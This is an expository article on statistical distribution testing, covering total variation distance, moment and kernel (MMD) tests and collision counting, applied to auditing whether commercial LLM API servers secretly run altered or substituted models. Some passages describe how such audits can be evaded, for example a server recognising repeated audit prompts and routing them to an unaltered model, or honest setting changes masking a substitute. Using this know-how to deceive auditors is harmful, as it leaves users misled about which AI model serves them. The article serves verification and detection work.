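# Testing whether two distributions match, and verifying a training distribution the verifier cannot see

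## What a distribution test must decide and what it may see

Distribution testing, a field between statistics and theoretical computer science, is the study of how many random draws someone needs to tell whether a data source follows a particular probability distribution or is far from doing so. In a common variant, the goal is to tell whether two sources have the same distribution.

Users of large language models face the second kind of question. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many people use those models through other companies' servers, where they cannot see what is running. A company can save money by storing the weights at lower precision, which changes the replies, and it need not tell anyone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed that the user send the same prompts to the server and to a trusted copy of the model, collect about ten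 replies per prompt from each, and test whether one distribution could have produced both sets of replies. In the summer of 2024, their test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit.

A language model gives different replies to the same prompt, so two collections of replies will differ even when the models are identical. The user therefore has to know how much difference chance alone produces.

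### Averages and how far they stray

A much smaller case has one prompt and three possible replies, "yes", "no" and "unsure", which the trusted model gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A list like this, with one probability for each possible value and a total of 1, is a discrete distribution. The number of possible values is the domain size, k, which is 3 here. The tester does not know an untrusted source's probabilities and has only n draws from it, where n is the sample size.

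Each reply scores 1 if it is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the average of the two scores weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.5 for the trusted model. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean. Both scores are 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25, and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.5.

The average score over n independent draws has the same mean as a single score, but its standard deviation, called the standard error, is smaller by a factor of √n. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for 100 draws is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and halving it would take 400 draws.

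By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lands at least t away from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². The average of 100 scores has variance 0.05² = 0.0025, so it lands 0.1 or more from its mean with probability at most 0.0025/0.01 = 0.25. The true probability is about 0.057. Although the bound is loose, it is widely used in the field because it needs only a mean and a variance. Many of the quantities that testers compute are sums of dependent terms, which the sharper inequalities for independent terms do not cover.

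### Total variation distance

Suppose the server's model answers "yes", "no" and "unsure" with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Reply | Trusted model | Server | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| no | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| unsure | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here 0.4/2 = 0.2. It is also the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event, where an event is a set of values. The event "yes" has probability 0.5 under one model and 0.3 under the other, a gap of 0.2. The event "yes or no" has probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, a gap of 0.1, and no event has a gap larger than 0.2. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no values.

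Most of the field uses this distance because, as the definition in terms of events shows, it limits how well any test can do. Suppose a test sees one reply, must name which of the two models produced it, and answers "server" when the reply is in a set S. If the reply came from the trusted model, the test errs with the probability that the trusted model gives to S. If it came from the server, the test errs with 1 minus the probability that the server gives to S. The two error probabilities therefore add up to 1 minus the amount by which the server's probability of S exceeds the trusted model's. That amount cannot exceed the total variation distance, so the sum is at least 1 minus the distance. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2024) gives this bound as the Pearson–Neyman lemma. The test that answers "server" exactly on the values more likely under the server reaches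 the bound. In the example, that test answers "server" on "no" and "unsure", and it errs with probability 0.5 on the trusted model and 0.3 on the server, which add up to 0.8, or 1 − 0.2. Randomising the test does not help, since a randomised test is an average of deterministic ones.

The lemma covers samples of any size, because a list of n draws is itself one draw from a distribution over lists. The relevant distance is then the one between the two distributions of lists, and more data helps because this distance grows with n.

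Total variation distance also obeys the data processing inequality, meaning that applying the same procedure to draws from both sources cannot increase the distance between them. If the user combines "no" and "unsure", the distributions become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7), which are still 0.2 apart. Combining "yes" and "no" instead gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), which are only 0.1 apart. The inequality holds because any event about the procedure's output corresponds to an event about its input, so any gap in the processed data was already present in the raw data. Canonne concludes that data that pass the test are nearly as good, for any algorithm, as data that truly have the property. This holds for each single draw, but for an algorithm that uses a million draws, the relevant distance is between lists of a million draws, which can be large even when the distance for one draw is tiny.

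A test that must detect a difference in the probability of any event can require a very large number of samples. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, describe total variation distance as the largest gap in averages over all yes/no functions of the data. A function used this way is called a distinguisher, because if its averages under two distributions differ, the distributions differ too. When each data point is a string of d yes/no features, checking that the strings are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. On a continuous domain, no finite number of samples is enough without an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

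Bun and colleagues therefore restrict the distinguishers, for instance to small decision trees that might pick out an overrepresented group of patients. The number of samples then depends on how rich the family of distinguishers is, not on the size of the domain. Gao and colleagues had to make a similar concession because, with the 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Llama 3's vocabulary and replies of up to 50 tokens, a single prompt has more than 10²⁵⁵ possible replies. Their preferred test compares two replies by counting the positions where their tokens match. In simulations with ten replies per prompt, it detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The test cannot distinguish some pairs of different distributions, however many replies the user collects.

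### The promise a tester makes

A tester for a property receives a distance ε and n independent draws from an unknown distribution. If the distribution has the property, the tester must accept with probability at least 2/3. If the distribution is ε-far from the property, meaning its total variation distance from every distribution with the property is greater than ε, the tester must reject with probability at least 2/3. Both conditions must hold for every distribution of the kind being tested. The sample complexity is the smallest n for which some tester meets them.

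In identity testing, the property is that the unknown distribution equals a fully known one. Uniformity testing is the case where the known distribution is uniform. In closeness testing, both distributions are unknown, the tester has draws from each, and the property is that they are equal.

The definition allows the tester to give either answer when the distribution differs from the target by ε or less, as when ε = 0.1 and the true distance is 0.04. Without this allowance, there would be no testers at all. *Lecture Notes for Testing Properties of Distributions* (Goldreich, 2016) shows why by constructing, for any sample size fixed in advance, a distribution that is not uniform but is too close to uniform for a sample of that size to reliably reveal the difference. For a domain of ten values and a sample of 1,000, the construction gives nine of the values probability 0.09995 and the tenth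 0.10045. In 1,000 draws, the tenth value turns up 100.45 times on average, compared with 100 for a uniform source, and this difference is much smaller than the count's standard deviation of about 9.5. A large enough sample would expose this distribution, but the construction would then supply one closer to uniform.

For coins, we can calculate a lower bound on the number of tosses a test needs to detect a small distance ε. Take two coins that land heads with probability (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, which are at distance ε. A lemma in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) shows that the distance between their distributions over lists of n tosses is at most ε√(2n). If a test errs with probability at most 1/3 on each coin, its two error probabilities sum to at most 2/3, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma this distance must be at least 1/3. Hence n must be at least 1/(18ε²),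 which is 556 tosses for ε = 0.01 and 55,556 for ε = 0.001. The bound goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

Because of this gap, acceptance is evidence that the distance is at most ε, but the distributions may still differ by a smaller amount. If the tester rejects, that is evidence that the distributions are not exactly equal, though the distance may be well below ε. In *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron defended the same allowance for graphs that represent designs, where a tester may accept a faulty design only if a few changes would repair it.

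Rejecting a nearly perfect source is sometimes a serious mistake. Tolerant testing therefore also requires the tester to accept every distribution within some smaller distance ε′ of the property, which can take far more samples. By the bounds Goldreich surveys, testing exact uniformity on k values takes a number of samples proportional to √k, while accepting everything near uniform takes at least a constant times k/log k. For a million values, √k is 1,000 and k/log k is roughly 72,000, constants aside.

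An error probability of 1/3 would be too high for an audit, but the figure is a convention, and repeating the test lowers it. After three runs on fresh samples, the majority answer is wrong only if at least two runs are wrong, which has probability at most 7/27, or about 0.26. Canonne uses Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent bounded terms to show that 18 ln(1/δ) runs, rounded up, reduce the error to δ. An error of 1% takes 83 runs, and one in a million takes 249. For some problems, a single test on a larger sample needs fewer samples in total than taking a majority vote. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) gives a formula for identity testing on a large domain in which the number of samples grows only with the square root of log(1/δ).

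Distribution testing bounds the probabilities of both a false alarm and a missed difference, at a finite sample size and in the worst case. Since Karl Pearson's χ² test of 1900, classical statisticians have tended instead to fix the probability of a false alarm, often at 5%, and then maximize the probability of detection. They have also tended to study what happens as the sample grows without limit.

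### Learning everything as a baseline

An obvious way to test a distribution for any property is to estimate the whole distribution, then check the estimate for that property. The natural estimate is the empirical distribution, which assigns each value a probability equal to its frequency in the sample.

The observed frequency of a value with probability p has variance p(1 − p)/n, so its expected error is at most √(p/n). The sum of these bounds over all k values is largest when the distribution is uniform, and halving it shows that the expected total variation distance is at most ½√(k/n). Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, adds that changing one draw moves the distance by at most 1/n, which keeps it close to its expected value. With k/ε² or (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) samples, whichever is larger, the estimate is within ε of the true distribution with probability at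 least 1 − δ.

Suppose there are k = 1,000 values and ε = 0.1, so k/ε² is 100,000 samples. If the distribution is uniform, each value appears about 100 times, give or take 10, so its measured frequency is off by roughly a tenth, or 0.0001. Half the sum of these 1,000 errors is about 0.05, which is the total variation distance between the measured frequencies and the true distribution.

An identity tester can learn the unknown distribution to within ε/2 and accept if the estimate is within ε/2 of the known reference. It accepts a distribution equal to the reference and rejects one that is ε-far, because an estimate within ε/2 of both would put the two within ε of each other. Learning to within ε/2 instead of ε takes four times as many samples, or 400,000 in the example. When both distributions are unknown, the tester learns each of them, and the number of samples is still proportional to k.

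Any learning method needs at least a constant times k/ε² draws. A tester has to output only one bit, and the main question is how many fewer draws it can use. Counting repeated values in the sample tests whether a distribution is uniform with about √k/ε² draws, or some 3,200 in the example, ignoring constant factors.

### Where the subject came from, and who draws the samples

Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan began property testing with functions, and Goldreich and colleagues extended it to graphs in their 1998 paper. That paper did not test distributions, although Canonne traces distribution testing to it. Goldreich recalls in a footnote to his lecture notes that he and his two coauthors considered including distributions but found no appealing example.

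The example came from work on graphs. In *On Testing Expansion in Bounded-Degree Graphs*, Goldreich and Ron (2000) tested whether short random walks on a graph spread out evenly. They ran many walks from one starting point and counted how often two of them ended at the same place. Their full result rested on a conjecture about graphs that they could not prove, but the counting argument did not depend on it. Later that year, Batu, Fortnow and colleagues studied distributions directly in *Testing that distributions are close*. They showed that a tester can compare two unknown distributions with a number of samples that grows roughly as k^(2/3), well below the linear number needed to learn both.

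Batu and colleagues assumed nothing about the shape of the distributions, but they specified that "the only allowed operation is independent sampling". The tester draws random values from each distribution, and earlier draws don't affect later ones.

Every bound above assumes that the samples are independent. Suppose a server stores its replies and returns each of them ten times. A user with 100 replies would compute a standard error of 0.05 for the share of "yes". But only ten of those replies are independent, so the standard error is actually 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. A majority vote over these replies is also less reliable than it seems.

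It matters just as much that the tester draws the samples. A user who audits a Llama endpoint sends the prompts and records the responses. But a company that recognised the audit could route those prompts to an unaltered copy of the model, and the user would be comparing the reference with itself. Someone checking what a model was trained on is usually in a worse position, because the trainer supplies the examples and may have chosen ones that will pass the test.

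## Comparing the mean and standard deviation of the data

Suppose the tester can draw freely from both sources and each draw is a number, such as the length of a reply. The simplest test computes the mean and standard deviation of each sample and rejects the hypothesis that the distributions match if either statistic differs between the samples by more than chance would explain.

If both sources have standard deviation σ and the tester takes n draws from each, each sample mean has a standard error of σ/√n. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Averages of many draws nearly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so they fall within 1.96 standard errors of their expected value about 95% of the time. A tester that rejects when the means differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference therefore raises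 a false alarm about 5% of the time. The same reasoning works for the standard deviations, whose difference has a standard error of about σ/√n when the data are Gaussian.

For example, suppose 400 replies from a trusted model average 212 words with a standard deviation of 60, and 400 replies from a server average 203 words with a standard deviation of 58. The standard error of the difference between the means is 60 × √(2/400), or about 4.2 words. The means differ by 9 words, more than twice the standard error, so the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions match. The standard deviations differ by 2 words, which is less than the standard error of about 3 for that difference, so they give no evidence of a mismatch.

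### When two numbers are enough

The mean and standard deviation completely determine a Gaussian distribution on the line. If both sources are Gaussian, comparing these two numbers is therefore a complete test of whether their distributions match.

To detect a difference of 0.1σ between the means, the tester needs about 2,600 draws from each source. The tester misses the difference when the observed gap is below 1.96 standard errors. To keep the chance of a miss to 5%, the true gap must be 1.645 standard errors above that threshold, or 3.605 in total. Setting 0.1σ equal to 3.605 × σ√(2/n) gives n = 2 × 36.05², or about 2,600. If the tester also compares standard deviations and allows each comparison a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 3,000 draws from each source.

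Chebyshev's inequality gives the same error rates without relying on the bell shape, but it requires 16,000 draws from each source. That is still a modest number for distinguishing two Gaussians whose means differ by 0.1σ, since their total variation distance is only about 0.04 and their domain is infinite.

The tester has to assume that the sources are Gaussian. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, describe a counterfeit that no test of a given sample size can reliably expose. Someone draws a very long list of numbers from a true Gaussian once, and the source then picks entries from that list at random. The total variation distance between this source and the Gaussian is 1, because a true Gaussian draw has probability zero of landing on any entry in the list. Yet the source's draws look exactly like Gaussian ones unless a number repeats,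 and with 676 million entries, a tester taking 2,600 draws would see a repeat less than once in 200 attempts.

### Differences that the mean and standard deviation miss

Outside such a family, two very different distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation.

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second distribution | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
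| Change | +1/12 | −3/12 | +3/12 | −1/12 |

Both distributions have mean 1.5 and variance 1.25, but their total variation distance is 1/3. Taking more draws does not help this comparison, because the sample means converge to the same number and so do the sample standard deviations. Yet the distributions are easy to tell apart by looking for the value 1, which the second never produces. The probability that the first produces no 1s in 20 draws is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

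The changes are in the proportions 1, −3, 3, −1. These add up to zero, so the total probability is still 1. Multiplying them by the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 0 − 3 + 6 − 3 = 0, so the mean does not change. Multiplying them by the squares 0, 1, 4 and 9 gives 0 − 3 + 12 − 9 = 0, so the mean square does not change. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so it does not change either. Any multiple of these changes would also preserve the mean and variance, but one-twelfth is the largest possible here because it reduces the probability of the value 1 to zero.

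A moment is the average of a power of the data, so the mean is the first moment and the mean square is the second. A tester could also compare the third moment, the average cube, which differs by 0.5 in this example. But shifting probability among the values 0 to 4 in the proportions 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 leaves the first three moments unchanged. Such a shift can turn the uniform distribution into (1/4, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/4), which is at distance 0.4 from it. For two distributions on k known values, matching moments guarantee equality only when the first k − 1 all match, and high moments are hard to estimate because rare large values dominate them.

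### Differences that they exaggerate

Even the mean and standard deviation are sensitive to rare, large values. Suppose a source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we move one millionth of its probability to the value 1,000,000. The total variation distance between the old and new sources is at most one millionth. But the mean rises by about 1, which is ten times the shift in the Gaussian example, and the variance rises by about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 10⁶, so the standard deviation rises to about 1,000.

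The tester will probably not notice the shift of 1 in the mean, because a sample of 2,600 draws has a 99.7% chance of missing the extreme value. If the value does turn up, the sample mean jumps by about 385. Detecting the shift as reliably as before would take about 13 million draws from each source.

Whether a mean shift of 1 exaggerates the difference between two distributions depends on what the numbers represent. If they are insurance claims, a one-in-a-million chance of paying out a million matters, and total variation distance would understate it because it ignores the size of the values. A tester who wants to know whether two sources produce different data can avoid the exaggeration by averaging only functions with values between 0 and 1. The averages of such a function under two distributions cannot differ by more than the distributions' total variation distance.

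### Choosing which averages to compare

Comparing means and standard deviations amounts to comparing the averages of two functions, x and x². A tester can choose a larger family of functions, such as one of the restricted sets of distinguishers that Bun and colleagues study. The distance between two distributions is then the largest difference between their averages for any function in the family.

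One such family tests whether a value lies in a given interval, and it avoids both of the problems above. The distance it gives between the two distributions on {0, 1, 2, 3} is 1/4, because the interval containing only the value 1 has probability 1/4 under one and 0 under the other. The total variation distance is slightly larger, 1/3, because the event that best distinguishes them, "0 or 2", is not an interval. Moving one millionth of the probability to a distant value changes the interval distance by at most one millionth.

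When the reference distribution is fully known, the tester compares the sample average of each function in the family with its average under the reference, and rejects if any gap exceeds ε/2. This works when all the sample averages are within ε/2 of the true ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, with ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, 2,119 draws are enough for a family of 1,000 functions. For a million functions, 3,501 are enough, because the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the family's size.

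There are infinitely many intervals, so counting functions cannot measure how rich that family is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures richness as the largest number d for which there are some d points such that the functions in the family can pick out every subset of them. Intervals have VC dimension 2 because, given any two points, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For a fixed chance of error, Bun and colleagues' tester needs a number of samples proportional to d/ε².

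The family of all yes/no functions on k values can pick out every subset of those values, so d equals k and the bound becomes k/ε², the number of samples needed to learn the distribution. By contrast, Bun and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of samples is enough to test against every function that a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can compute. This result covers only the number of samples, and going through all those circuits one by one would take far too long.

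If the tester accepts, that is evidence that no function in the family has averages more than ε apart under the two distributions. The distributions may still differ greatly in ways the family does not capture, and two different distributions can even be at distance zero. The Gaussian counterfeit is at total variation distance 1 from the real distribution, yet nearly every interval-based test of a reasonable size will accept it.

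Sometimes a small family of events is enough to capture total variation distance. The event that best separates two distributions is the set of values where one density is higher than the other. For two different Gaussians on the line, the densities cross at most twice, so this set is a half-line, an interval or everything outside an interval. If the tester knows that both sources are Gaussian, comparing the probabilities of intervals and half-lines is as good as comparing those of all events. Bun and colleagues use the same idea to test distributions on many features whose probabilities follow a small decision tree.

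### How well a family fits noise

The VC dimension does not depend on the reference distribution, although some families are much less expressive on the data that occur. Bun and colleagues obtain sharper bounds from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family can fit random labels. To compute it, we draw m points from the reference, label each plus or minus at random with equal probability, and find the function in the family whose outputs match the most labels. The score is 1 if it matches all the labels and 0 if it matches half. The Rademacher complexity is the average score over many repetitions.

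When the score at m points is at most ε/16, a tester needs about m samples, plus a number proportional to 1/ε². It first measures the score on its own sample and rejects if the score is high, because a sample from the reference would have a low score. If the score is low, the sample averages are close to the true averages for the whole family at once, so the tester can rely on them.

If instead the score at m points is above 4ε, where m is at least a constant times 1/ε², then every tester needs at least a constant times √m samples. The proof builds a counterfeit much like the Gaussian one. It draws m points from the reference and splits them by coin toss into two roughly equal lists. Because the family fits random labels well, some function has clearly different averages on the two lists, so at least one list must be more than ε from the reference. A tester that takes far fewer than √m draws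 from that list rarely gets a repeat, so it cannot tell the list from the reference.

With m = 10,000, the two bounds are on the order of 10,000 and 100 samples. Bun and colleagues note that each bound is nearly exact for some families, so the Rademacher complexity alone cannot determine the number of samples. Unions of k intervals on a line are an example near the smaller bound. Testing against them takes only about √k samples, whereas learning to classify with them takes a number proportional to k.

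### Learners that check moments first

Moment checks can be useful when the differences they miss don't harm the later use of the data. A well-studied example in machine learning theory is learning a halfspace, a rule that computes a weighted sum of an example's features and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. When some of the labels are wrong, the known algorithms for finding a nearly optimal halfspace are fast only if the features follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. If they don't, the algorithm still returns a rule. The user can measure that rule's error rate on fresh examples but, as Gollakota and colleagues point out, cannot tell whether a much better halfspace exists.

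In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) proposed pairing each learner with a tester. If the features are Gaussian, the tester must accept with high probability. For every other distribution, the probability that the tester accepts and the learner then returns a rule worse than promised must be low. The tester may accept a distribution that is far from Gaussian if the learner still performs as promised on it.

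Their tester for halfspaces estimates the averages of products of a limited number of features and compares them with the values expected for Gaussian data. The tester and learner both discard examples with very large coordinates, since these averages might otherwise be infinite. Their combined running time is the number of features raised to a power of roughly 1/ε⁴. Gollakota and colleagues reduced the power to roughly 1/ε², which matches the best known learners that assume Gaussian data.

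They also worked out exactly when matching moments is enough to keep a function's average nearly the same. Suppose a yes/no function always lies between two low-degree polynomials whose averages under the reference are nearly equal. If another distribution has nearly the same low moments, the polynomials have nearly the same averages under it, as long as their coefficients are not too large. The function's average lies between theirs, so it cannot change much either. Gollakota and colleagues also proved the converse. If no such pair of polynomials exists, the function has a noticeably different average under some distribution that passes the moment check.

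The example on {0, 1, 2, 3} shows how this fails for the mean and standard deviation, which allow only polynomials of degree at most two. For the function that is 1 at the value 1 and 0 elsewhere, the best quadratic above it is x(3 − x)/2, whose average under the uniform distribution is 1/2, and the best one below it is 0. So a distribution with the same mean and variance as the uniform distribution can give the value 1 any probability from 0 to 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality also comes from placing a quadratic above a yes/no function. It limits the probability of landing two or more standard deviations from the mean to 1/4, while for a Gaussian that probability is under 5%. Matching higher moments as well narrows the range of possible probabilities.

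For some rules, no fast check exists. One algorithm learns convex regions from Gaussian data in time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester and learner for this task together need time exponential in the number of features. The original testers also required the moments of one particular target distribution. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) removed this restriction for halfspaces with a tester that accepts every distribution in a family.

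Bun and colleagues showed that a learner of this kind can serve as a distribution test. The tester assigns the label 1 to draws from the unknown source and 0 to draws from the reference, mixes them in equal numbers, and uses the learner to predict the labels. The best function in the family has an error rate of half of 1 minus the distance. It errs 40% of the time if the distance is 0.2, and 50% of the time, the same as random guessing, if the sources are identical. The tester rejects if the learner rejects or if the learner's rule does noticeably better than guessing on fresh examples.

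### Comparing similarities with a kernel

Searching through a large family is often slow, but for some families the largest difference has a simple formula. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two data points are. The family contains weighted sums of such similarity scores, with a limit on their overall size. The largest difference in averages over this family is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Its square is

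MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E denotes an average, x and x′ are independent draws from the first source, and y and y′ are independent draws from the second. In words, it is the average similarity within the first source plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. The tester estimates each term by averaging over pairs in its samples.

The choice of kernel determines which differences MMD² detects. With k(x, y) = (1 + xy)², MMD² is twice the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in mean squares. This is zero whenever the means and standard deviations agree, so this kernel misses the same differences as the test at the start of this section. With a kernel that is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each value. For the two distributions on {0, 1, 2,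 3}, that is about 0.14.

The Gaussian kernel, a common choice for numerical data, falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. Its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains why: comparing averages with this kernel amounts to blurring both distributions with a Gaussian, and different distributions remain different after blurring. As an example, Gretton and colleagues compared a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution that has the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails. From 20,000 draws, they computed the function whose average differs most between the two. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

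This guarantee does not limit how many draws a tester needs, because blurring can make a difference extremely small. For the counterfeit list of 676 million Gaussian numbers, the MMD is typically below 1/26,000 even though the total variation distance is 1. Gretton and colleagues describe the choice of family as a compromise, because the family must be rich enough to separate the distributions but restricted enough that the sample averages quickly approach the true ones.

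### Testing which model a server runs

Gao and colleagues faced this compromise in their audits of Llama servers. A kernel that is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise would detect any difference given enough replies, but with ten per prompt there may be no identical replies to count. A kernel that compares all the substrings of two replies can also detect any difference, but it is slow to compute. In their simulations, both had less power than the kernel used in their preferred test, which simply counts matching tokens.

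The squared MMD for this simpler kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with probability 1/2 each, and another chooses "yes" or "no" independently for each word. Both models produce "yes" half the time in each position, so the MMD is zero, although the total variation distance is 1/2. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the changes that servers commonly make also alter the frequencies of individual tokens.

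In the simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages. To set the threshold, they drew both samples from the trusted model 1,000 times and took the MMD that 5% of the pairs exceeded. Commercial servers often return plain text instead of tokens, so they also ran a harder version that compares characters. With Llama 3.1 8B as the trusted model, that version gave the following results.

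| What the server ran instead | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| The same model in 4-bit precision | 100% |
| The same model in 8-bit precision | 7% |
| The same model with a hidden watermark in its text | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B | 100% |

The 7% detection rate for 8-bit precision is barely above the false alarm rate. But the test detected further training more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

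Gao and colleagues treated both 32-bit and 16-bit precision as honest when they audited real servers. They ran one test against each, with a 1% false alarm rate, and a server failed only if both tests rejected. Perplexity failed on all four of its Llama models. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Together AI passed every test, although it had disclosed that it reduces the precision of its models. The test often misses 8-bit precision, so passing does not show that a server runs the model at full precision. The paper discloses that Liang, who co-wrote it, co-founded Together AI.

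The distribution can change without the replies getting worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD between servers accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some exceptions were pairs of models that both failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

A server can also easily recognise an audit that repeats the same prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the server only once and generate many replies to it on a trusted copy of the model. They score every reply by how far down its tokens tend to appear on the trusted model's list of likely next tokens, then record where the server's score ranks among the trusted ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the auditor tests whether the ranks are uniform. With the same number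 of paid requests, this test detected differences more often than MMD in all their experiments, including those where only some of the replies came from another model.

Both methods assume that the auditor knows the server's settings. But honest providers choose different temperatures (which control how random the replies are), penalise repeated words to different degrees and add their own hidden instructions, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore requires a test to accept the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With thresholds wide enough to accept them all, its adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a server that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The MMD version used only two replies per prompt, but a separate check with ten replies per prompt also detected nothing, even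 when the other model answered 25% of requests.

*API-TAIL* uses means and standard deviations to score individual replies. For each reply, it calculates how surprising the text is under the claimed model, subtracts the surprise expected from that model and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero, which removes any shift that affects all the replies. Finally, it counts how many replies still score above 3. This helps distinguish an honest change of settings, which tends to shift the whole batch, from a substitute model, which produces individual replies that stand out.

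On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the method detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and settings tested. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings, the method detected no cases with either 200 or 400 requests.

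## Testing against a known distribution by counting repeated values

Comparing means and standard deviations fails when different distributions share them, and it makes no sense for data that are not numbers. A tester can instead compute a test statistic, which is a single number calculated from the whole sample, such as the number of pairs of draws that have the same value. The test statistic varies from sample to sample, so it has its own mean and standard deviation.

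Suppose a statistic has mean 100 when the source matches a known reference and mean 140 when the source is ε-far from it. The tester rejects if the statistic is above 120, so it errs only when the statistic is at least 20 from its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of error is at most 1/3 if the standard deviation is at most 20/√3 (about 11.5). Canonne calls the gap between the two means the signal and the standard deviation the noise. A test works when the signal is a few times larger than the noise, and more samples help because the signal grows faster than the noise.

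The rule must hold for every ε-far distribution, and each one gives the statistic a different mean and standard deviation. Bounding the standard deviation for all of them is usually the difficult part of the proof, according to *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016).

### The collision probability

The simplest reference is the uniform distribution on k values. To test for it, Goldreich and Ron counted collisions, which are pairs of draws with the same value. If a value has probability p, two independent draws both give that value with probability p², so the probability of a collision is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the values. For the model that answers "yes", "no" and "unsure" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. For three equally likely answers, it is 1/3.

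The uniform distribution always has the lowest collision probability. If we write each probability as 1/k plus a deviation, the deviations add up to zero, and expanding the squares gives

Σ pᵢ² = 1/k + Σ (pᵢ − 1/k)².

When the distribution is ε-far from uniform, the absolute deviations add up to more than 2ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of the k deviations add up to at least the square of that total, divided by k, which is more than 4ε²/k. So the collision probability is exactly 1/k for the uniform distribution and more than (1 + 4ε²)/k for any distribution that is ε-far from it. The tester puts its threshold halfway, at (1 + 2ε²)/k.

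With k = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, a distribution that is far from uniform has a collision probability at least a quarter higher than the uniform distribution's. The increase is smallest when every value's probability differs from 1/k by the same amount, so the standard hard example gives half the values probability 1.5/k and the other half 0.5/k.

A sample of n draws contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 2,771 draws, there are about 3.84 million pairs, which produce an average of 384 collisions if the source is uniform and 480 in the hard example. The tester rejects if it counts 432 or more collisions. Most of the 10,000 values never appear in the sample, but the tester can work with so few draws because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

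### How much the count varies

If the pairs were independent, the variance of the count would be nearly equal to its mean, as it is for any count of many rare independent events. But some pairs share a draw, such as draws 1 and 2 and draws 2 and 3. If draws 1 and 2 match, their value is probably one of the more likely ones, so draw 3 is more likely to match too. In the hard example, a match between draws 1 and 2 raises the probability that draw 3 matches draw 2 from 1.25/k to 1.4/k.

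Let c be the collision probability and t the probability that three draws all match, which is the sum of the cubed probabilities. The variance of the number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × c(1 − c) + n(n − 1)(n − 2) × (t − c²).

The first term is the variance for independent pairs, and the second comes from pairs that share a draw. For a uniform source, t and c² both equal 1/k², so the second term is zero. This is because another draw matches the shared draw with probability 1/k, whatever the shared draw's value.

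| 2,771 draws from 10,000 values | Uniform | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of collisions | 384 | 480 |
| Variance from independent pairs | 384 | 480 |
| Variance from shared draws | 0 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Error probability by Chebyshev's inequality | at most 17% | at most 23% |
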